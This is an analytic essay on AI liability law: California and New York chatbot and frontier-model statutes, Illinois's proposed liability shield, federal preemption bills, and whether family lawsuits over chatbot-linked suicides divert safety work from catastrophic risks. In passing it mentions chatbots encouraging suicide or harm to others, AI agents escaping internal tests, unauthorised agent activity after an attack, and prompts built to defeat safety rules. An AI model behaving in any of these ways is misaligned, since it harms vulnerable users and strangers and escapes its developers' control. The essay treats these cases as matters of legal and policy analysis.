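A statute can supply the standard of care. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness, so the plaintiff needn't persuade a jury that a sensible company would have acted differently. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law aimed to prevent, to someone in the group it aimed to protect. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and the sea washed a farmer's sheep overboard. The English court rejected the farmer's claim because the order was meant to prevent disease, not drowning.

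Legislators can also include a savings clause, a provision that leaves other legal claims intact.

Chatbot statutes can make compliance a defence. In most product cases, compliance is only evidence, which a jury may weigh and reject. Florida goes further and presumes that a product is not defective if it met government safety rules that address the harm in question and that the maker had to meet before selling it. The plaintiff can still rebut the presumption.

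Finally, legislators can displace the claim altogether. When federal law displaces state law, including law made by state judges, this is called preemption.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025)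 lists what the reports must cover, including protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

Those reports may help plaintiffs as much as the rules do. An operator that has counted its crisis referrals, using the "evidence-based methods" the law requires, can hardly tell a jury that it did not foresee the danger.

Under the text in ETO's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family suing for negligence could also use a violation to raise the presumption in section 669, since the law plainly aims to protect users from suicide. The law came too late for the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but it was in force when Mathias Habib asked ChatGPT about ending his life. OpenAI could answer that California did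 not legislate for a user in Lebanon, or that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion.

Strangers would get much less from SB 243. Suppose a chatbot with no suicide protocol encourages a man who kills his mother and then himself. Her relatives would probably fail under section 669 for the same reason as the farmer with the sheep, because the protocol is meant to prevent self-harm, not harm to others. They would have a slightly better argument under SB 243's own right to sue, which belongs to an injured "person", not only a user, but they would still have to show that the missing protocol caused her death.

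SB 243 has a savings clause. As Skadden summarises it, the law's duties are cumulative and do not relieve operators of obligations under other laws. A company with an excellent protocol can therefore still be negligent for another reason, such as a design that deepens a user's delusions.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A family in New York would therefore have to bring an ordinary tort claim and offer the violation as evidence of negligence, and the company would reply that legislators deliberately chose public enforcement. California's law, by contrast, includes a private right to sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this right has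 drawn attention because of the damages it might produce, and describes the law as the first to include protections tailored to minors.

The GUARD Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make it a crime to provide chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct or encourage suicide. A court could use those rules as a standard of care, but only for the harms they address.

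The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would go much further toward a general duty of care. It would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by treating AI systems as products under federal law, and it would let injured people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill is not limited to chatbots or children, and it would let states adopt stronger protections. If a system escaped during an internal test, however, it would still be unclear whether the developer had put any product on the market.

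A third proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combines a duty of care for chatbot developers with federal evaluations of advanced models. Mondaq says the proposal's savings clause would protect "generally applicable law", including common law. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that the proposal had not been formally introduced and was unlikely to advance in its current form.

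### Frontier models

SB 53 addresses catastrophic harm more directly. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Only California's attorney general can seek its penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The act also preserves other legal duties and remedies.

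Victims of an AI-assisted attack could try to use SB 53 as the farmer used the order about pens, and with better prospects, because the law addresses mass death. If a developer's framework promised outside testing for help with biological weapons and the developer skipped it, the victims could argue that the violation was presumptively negligent. But each developer writes its own framework, and a company that promises little is less likely to break its promises, so negligence per se would weigh most heavily on the companies that had promised most. Ordinary negligence partly corrects for that, because a jury may find that the framework itself was inadequate.

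New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a statutory general duty of care. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final law omits that rule.

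The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers an affirmative defence to some civil claims if state-approved private bodies certified their systems. Pillsbury, a law firm, called that version a "certification shield".

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such defence. *SB 813* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer is sued for harm, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the jury can hear about the audit and still find the developer careless. The jury can also hear that the developer paid for the audit, since auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess as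 long as the fee does not depend on the result.

SB 813 does not establish liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so a plaintiff who proves nothing more will probably lose, though the failure could still count alongside other evidence. California legislators removed one defence with AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, and declined to create another in SB 813. Neither law decides whether a developer owes a duty to strangers.

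### The Illinois shield, and the one for guns

Illinois considered much stronger protection for developers. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer of such a model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release.

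A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from AI conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. The shield therefore covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but families suing over a single suicide would have kept their claims.

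This would have produced a strange drop in liability at 100 deaths. At $13 million a life, the figure used earlier for a mass-casualty attack, a careless developer would owe about $1.3 billion for an autonomous attack that killed 99 people but nothing for one that killed 100.

The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer could skip the new protocol and report if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in risk or capability from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, provided that it had a comparable protocol. Because the text required it to follow the protocol only before release, it would not have lost the shield by monitoring users carelessly afterwards.

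*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reporting and make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the intentional-or-reckless standard in the bill OpenAI supported set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil, whose proposals on punitive damages would push liability in the opposite direction, called that bill "pretty indefensible".

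Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll came from an advocacy group, and its question invited a no. But the exemption bill did stall. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists four successive deadlines, after which the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote. Legislators passed a different frontier-safety bill, SB 315.

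The gun industry has a legal shield that AI developers lack. In 2005, after cities and shooting victims had spent years suing gunmakers, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against makers and sellers over criminal misuse of their guns. Someone hurt when a defective gun fires by accident can still sue. An equivalent law for AI would let chatbot users keep their claims but bar claims by people whom users attack.

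The gun law's exceptions show how a narrow statute can become more useful to plaintiffs once Congress shields an industry from suits. One exception lets victims sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), victims of a shooting at a Jewish community centre in Los Angeles argued that California's general negligence law, section 1714, qualified because legislators had written it into the Civil Code. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Ten years later Connecticut's highest court allowed families from Sandy Hook Elementary School to use the same exception because they relied on a state law against unfair trade practices. The gunmaker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, section 1714 would be little help to an attack victim, and a specific law such as SB 53 might be the only basis for a suit.

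### When federal law blocks a state claim

The US Supreme Court has reached different results depending on what Congress wrote and what regulators had actually decided.

Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and sued Honda for negligent design. Federal rules had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while the government phased them in. Under a savings clause in the underlying statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still ruled against her, five to four. The majority held that a state duty to install airbags would have obstructed the regulators' plan to introduce a mix of devices gradually, and that the savings clause did not protect claims that created such a conflict.

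Charles Riegel nearly died when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after the rigorous review it gives the riskiest medical devices, and federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement" that differed from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), eight Supreme Court justices agreed that state negligence and strict-liability duties are requirements. Riegel's claims failed, though plaintiffs can still sue when a device's maker broke the federal rules.

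In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the drugmaker Wyeth for Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug the wrong way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court let the verdict stand because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own and Congress had never barred such suits over drugs. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's statement, in the introduction to a rule, that its approval overrode state claims.

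AI developers are currently in a weaker position than any of these companies. No federal agency approves AI models before release, the way one approved the catheter in *Riegel*, and no federal rule gives developers a choice among safeguards, the way the car rules did for carmakers. A voluntary evaluation agreement with the government is much weaker than either.

### Preemption after the December 2025 order

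Before the order, opponents of state AI laws had sought a ban from Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee warned that a ban on regulating AI could also block wrongful-death suits, because courts have read "regulating" to include the common law.

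President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". But an executive order cannot repeal a state's negligence law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to set a national standard and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If "penalising" covered damages, this restriction would work much like the gun shield.

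In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. *Wyeth* partly supports EPIC, because under it courts do not simply accept an agency's opinion about preemption.

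The pressure has had effects without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. In Utah, a frontier-safety bill died in the state senate after the White House told the senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both were regulatory measures. Nothing comparable has happened to negligence law, which some advocates of preemption want to keep. Ball's model bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would pause state AI regulation for three years but "clarify and reinforce the common law".

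The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill is narrower. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still protect minors and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

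Negligence is a general law, so most of the suits would survive. The wording still gives developers an argument, because under *Riegel* "requirement" can include a duty found by a court. If a victim claimed that a developer should have warned the police about a planned mass-casualty attack, the developer could call that a new duty to report incidents. The more a judge tailored a duty to AI developers, the harder it would be for the plaintiff to argue that it was general law.

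The bill is more likely to block court orders than damages. Florida has asked for independent safeguards and an order letting outside inspectors into OpenAI, and both would come close to what the bill's auditing section covers. State lawyers would argue that consumer-protection and nuisance laws apply to everyone, and a judge would have to decide whether an order under a general law counts as targeting AI if its terms concern only AI.

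The bill would give immunity to developers' auditors but not to developers. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that met its obligations could not be held liable. Victims could still use the auditor's findings in suits against developers. The auditor would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is nearly the question a jury answers under the risk-benefit test. Developers would have to publish redacted reports.

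The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says the original preemption clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan has since moved away from that clause, and her 19 November outline would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without enough votes to override a presidential veto on their own. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

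| Law or bill | Status, early December 2026 | Effect on a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | In force | Keeps it; a violation can help prove carelessness toward a user |
| Companion law (New York) | In force | No private right to sue; a violation may be evidence |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Keeps it; a broken safety framework may be evidence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | No private right to sue |
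| SB 813 (California) | Signed; auditor criteria due by 2028 | Audit is evidence, not a defence |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Stalled in the Senate | Would remove it for the largest harms, absent intent or recklessness |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Proposed | Would add a federal product claim |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed; under revision | General law survives; AI-specific duties in three areas are at risk |

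### Can judges build on a narrow statute?

Developers can argue that legislators considered catastrophic harm and chose disclosure instead of liability. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care against mass-casualty risks, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous deployments. A cautious judge could cite that history when weighing the *Rowland* factors, even without finding that any statute displaced the duty.

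The argument is weak in California. Courts there give little weight to failed bills, since bills can fail for many reasons. The failures also support both sides, because legislators abandoned the defence in the first version of SB 813 too. The savings clauses in SB 243 and SB 53 are better evidence because they are law. Section 1714 already imposes a duty, so legislative silence leaves it in place. Silence would hurt plaintiffs more in a state where judges have to create the duty first.

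Plaintiffs can argue that judges may build on the policy behind a statute. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), a dock worker's widow had no claim under federal maritime law for his death aboard an unseaworthy ship. The US Supreme Court created one for her, although no statute had done so. It reasoned that wrongful-death statutes in every state proved there was a settled public policy. Eight years later, the Court refused to add damages for lost companionship to a federal statute on deaths at sea, because Congress had already specified what families could recover. So judges have more room to expand liability when legislators have not already set its limits.

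The California Supreme Court did this with an alcohol law in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971). A bar owner allegedly served a customer until after five in the morning, knowing that he would drive home down a steep mountain road. The customer hit another car and injured its driver. State law made it a crime to serve someone who was obviously drunk but gave injured people no right to sue. The court reasoned that the law was meant to protect the public, applied the presumption in section 669, and let the injured driver's claim against the bar owner proceed.

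The alcohol-law precedent is the best one for turning SB 53 into a duty toward strangers, because SB 53, like the alcohol law, protects the public and leaves enforcement to officials. SB 243 is a poorer basis for that duty because its suicide rules protect the person using the chatbot.

But the bar owners' duty did not last. In 1978 the court extended the reasoning in *Vesely* to private hosts, and within months the legislature overturned both decisions by name and added the shield in section 1714 for people who serve alcohol. If a court held AI developers liable for their users' attacks, the developers' lobbyists could ask for a similar shield, with section 1714 as a model for its wording.

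## Do consumer-harm suits pull safety work away from catastrophic risks?

Suits over chatbots and suicide could lead AI companies to move safety staff from unlikely disasters to the harms that families are suing over. The published evidence doesn't show whether this has happened, because the available staff counts don't separate the two kinds of work. Studies of other industries suggest that litigation mostly changes what companies do in the product line they are being sued over.

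### How a lawsuit could shrink another team

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained how rewarding one task can damage another. One example was paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity and writing. In the main version of the model, an employee's costs depend on the total effort spent on all tasks, so a bigger reward for one task draws effort from the rest. A fixed wage can then be the best contract, even if the employer can measure some of the work accurately.

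An AI company facing lawsuits is in roughly the teacher's position. A suicide can lead to a lawsuit, with chat logs as evidence and possibly a large award, but nobody can measure a disaster that the company's staff prevented.

Suppose a company has 100 safety engineers, half working on harm to users and half on catastrophic risks. Suppose also that each team's results grow with the square root of its size, so a team must quadruple to double its results. If lawsuits then double what the company gains by preventing harm to users, and it can't hire, it does best by moving engineers until 80 work on harm to users and 20 on catastrophic risks. At that point, one more engineer would be worth the same to the company on either team.

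If the company can hire freely at a constant salary, the team working on harm to users grows to 200 and the team working on catastrophic risks stays at 50, because the suits have not changed the value of that team's work to the company. Some work also serves both aims. The last column of the table shows the results if an engineer working on harm to users does half as much to reduce catastrophic risks as a specialist would.

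| Illustrative company | Engineers on harm to users | Engineers on catastrophic risks | Effective staff on catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suits | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| After, with no hiring | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After, with 25 hires | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| After, with free hiring | 200 | 50 | 150 |

The overlap cuts the loss from 60 percent to 20 percent when the company can't hire, and hiring 25 more engineers eliminates it. AI companies have plenty of money, but experienced researchers, computing time and executives' attention are scarce. Diversion therefore seems most likely in the months just after a suit, before the company can recruit.

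Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For an AI company, that would mean a separate catastrophic-risk team with its own budget. They also suggested weakening the reward for the measurable task, which here would mean reducing liability for harm to users and would hurt the families. A better option is to attach legal consequences to the neglected work as well, and the Hugging Face attack has begun to do that. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity linked to its models. Each is a potential plaintiff with an interest in how OpenAI contains its agents.

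### Work that serves both aims

How much the work on consumer harm also reduces catastrophic risk depends on the safeguard. Parental controls do nothing to stop a biological attack. But OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which it described as better at following safety rules and resisting prompts designed to defeat them. Developers need the same resistance when users try to extract instructions for a weapon.

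Lawsuits also bring out information. In discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, a bereaved family has good reason to ask who approved a launch and how long testing lasted, and the answers would bear on every risk the model posed. The Raines already cite the alleged complaint by OpenAI's preparedness team that its testing was squeezed. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing.

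The public may benefit less than this suggests, because courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before a trial makes them public.

### What the companies changed after families sued

Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and start checking users' ages.

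Given the timing, the suits are a likely cause of Character.AI's ban on teens talking to its chatbots, but not the only one. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven chatbot companies, and SB 243 was about to take effect. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a "good first step" but said it left in place the features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent.

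Character.AI also promised to fund a nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab. According to K-12 Dive, the lab will focus on safety in AI entertainment tools, so it is unlikely to study weapons or AI agents that escape human control. But Character.AI runs an entertainment app, so it probably had little catastrophic-risk work to divert.

OpenAI is a better test because it works on both consumer harms and catastrophic risks. On 2 September 2025, days after the Raines sued, it published a 120-day plan that included parental controls and alerts to parents when ChatGPT detects acute distress in a teenager. It said the work was already under way and that it had begun assembling a council of outside experts earlier that year. The suit may therefore have accelerated or publicised changes OpenAI had already begun.

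*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports the results of work that more than 170 clinicians helped with. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts counted 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. OpenAI also estimated that its newest models behaved reliably more than 95 percent of the time in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. These are the company's own measurements, and the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

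OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. That change will probably outlast the news coverage. It could give testers a stronger case for more time or, if the launch date doesn't move, leave less time for tests of dangerous capabilities. Nothing OpenAI has published shows which happened.

### Who works on catastrophic risks

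Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at four AI companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, they had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The estimate covers one moment in March 2026. Showing whether the suits pulled staff away from work on catastrophic risks would require counts from before and after the suits that separate that work from work on user harm.

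Published research is another rough measure of safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) calculated what share of several companies' publications concerned safety and found that OpenAI's was rising. This is some evidence that safety work has not collapsed, although the author cautions that companies differ in what they choose to publish.

Some of the concerns about safety work at OpenAI arose before any family sued. In August 2024, two months before the *Garcia* suit, Fortune (2024) quoted former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "increasingly marginalized". He said his concerns dated from before November 2023.

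According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and the company replied that the team remains. Even if the newspaper was right, the suicide suits would be only one possible cause, and commercial growth is another. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's open roles and from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's. Job adverts show hiring plans rather than current staff, but these suggest that safety teams compete for money and attention with sales as well as with each other.

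Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack and a year after *Raine*, OpenAI said new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs. This suggests that a year of suits over suicides had not stopped OpenAI from spending more on safety. But the spending followed a serious incident, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would spend on a danger that had not yet caused harm.

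### What liability did to other industries

The data on manufacturers and medical devices are better than any available on AI companies. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, but at very high costs it lowered that ratio. Because the study compared different firms at one time, some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result.

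*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that suits against a supplier reduced innovation in medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied it with polymer. Suppliers became wary of selling to any implant maker. The paper compared patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because they were the subject of the suits. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers.

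DuPont's own research did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

An AI developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers could react as DuPont did, by withdrawing from small markets with large legal risks, such as apps for people in distress. Outside researchers who need to work with dangerous capabilities could also lose access, because they bring in little revenue.

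*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024) is the closest test of diversion. It followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was a defendant, about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category under litigation. Its applications in other categories, even closely related ones, did not decline, and its patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones.

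If AI companies behaved the same way, suits over suicide would slow or improve companion features and leave safety work on biological weapons and containment unaffected. But the device companies' other categories earned money and had managers to defend their budgets. A catastrophic-risk team earns nothing directly, so an executive paying for litigation might find it easier to cut. The study can't show whether this would happen, because none of its outcomes measures work that has no market.

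### Is it safer not to look?

Liability could discourage companies from studying dangers, since plaintiffs can use internal warnings against them. Megan Garcia did this with warnings that Google's employees allegedly gave. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues that companies will avoid research that would put them at a disadvantage in court.

Galasso and Luo found some support for the fear behind this argument. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration collected some reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database it did not disclose. The researchers found that the amount of public information about such events substantially affected how likely companies were to be sued. A company that expects disclosure to bring suits has a reason to disclose less.

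Whether a company saves money by not testing depends on the cost of acting on what a test finds. Suppose a test costs $1 million and there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a flaw that would lead to $200 million in damages. The company could fix the flaw for $20 million. Testing and fixing any flaw found would therefore cost $3 million on average. Without the test, the company would expect to pay $20 million on average if courts always held it liable for what it should have known. It would expect to save money by not testing only if it put the chance of being held liable below 15 percent.

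If the only fix is instead a delay costing $150 million, testing costs $16 million on average, and not testing is cheaper unless the chance of liability is above 80 percent. The incentive not to test is therefore stronger for dangers that might delay a release, as many catastrophic risks would, than for dangers that a new refusal rule can fix. It is stronger still if the damages would exceed what the company could pay.

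Negligence law addresses part of the problem by holding a company responsible for risks that a reasonable company would have discovered. Strict liability goes further, because a maker can be liable for a defect even if it didn't know about it. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models research as a firm sampling possible designs to find out how safe its product can be. On this view, research produces safer products as well as damaging evidence, and a company that pays for injuries has a reason to want the safer products. Laws such as SB 53 can also require large developers to assess and publish risks they might prefer to ignore.

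Federal rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but California has allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines could therefore try to show a jury that GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI published that comparison anyway, two months after the Raines sued. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, though a company has more reason to disclose a problem it believes it has reduced than one it can't solve.

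Outside research may be more vulnerable. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to third-party safety organisations, and the three warned that their colleagues would now hesitate to talk to them. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside evaluation. Nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits played a part, but the dismissals might make remaining staff more cautious whatever the reason.

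### Child safety and catastrophic-risk law

Politicians also have limited time, and a law on chatbots and children is easier to explain than one on AI agents escaping a test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on whether one worry displaces another. They tested the reverse effect, whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias and misinformation.

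Three online experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it.

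Participants saw a handful of headlines once, and the researchers measured opinions, not votes or company budgets. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The article's regressions also cover only the catastrophic headlines, so they do not show whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about catastrophe.

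Other research suggests that attention to consumer harms may build support for safety work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The study tested messages on 1,063 people. But people who are more concerned about AI won't necessarily support rules on testing AI for bioweapons risks. A voter worried about chatbots might be satisfied with age checks.

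The legislative evidence is mixed. California's SB 243, which protects young users, and SB 53, which regulates catastrophic risk, both took effect in January 2026, so work on the first did not prevent the second. Child-safety and AI-risk groups later worked together on the suit against five developers that Public Citizen announced in November. But the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act preserved state child-safety laws and not state rules on disclosing catastrophic risks. A bargain like that could satisfy campaigners whose main concern is children and leave those focused on catastrophic risk with only a federal law to rely on.
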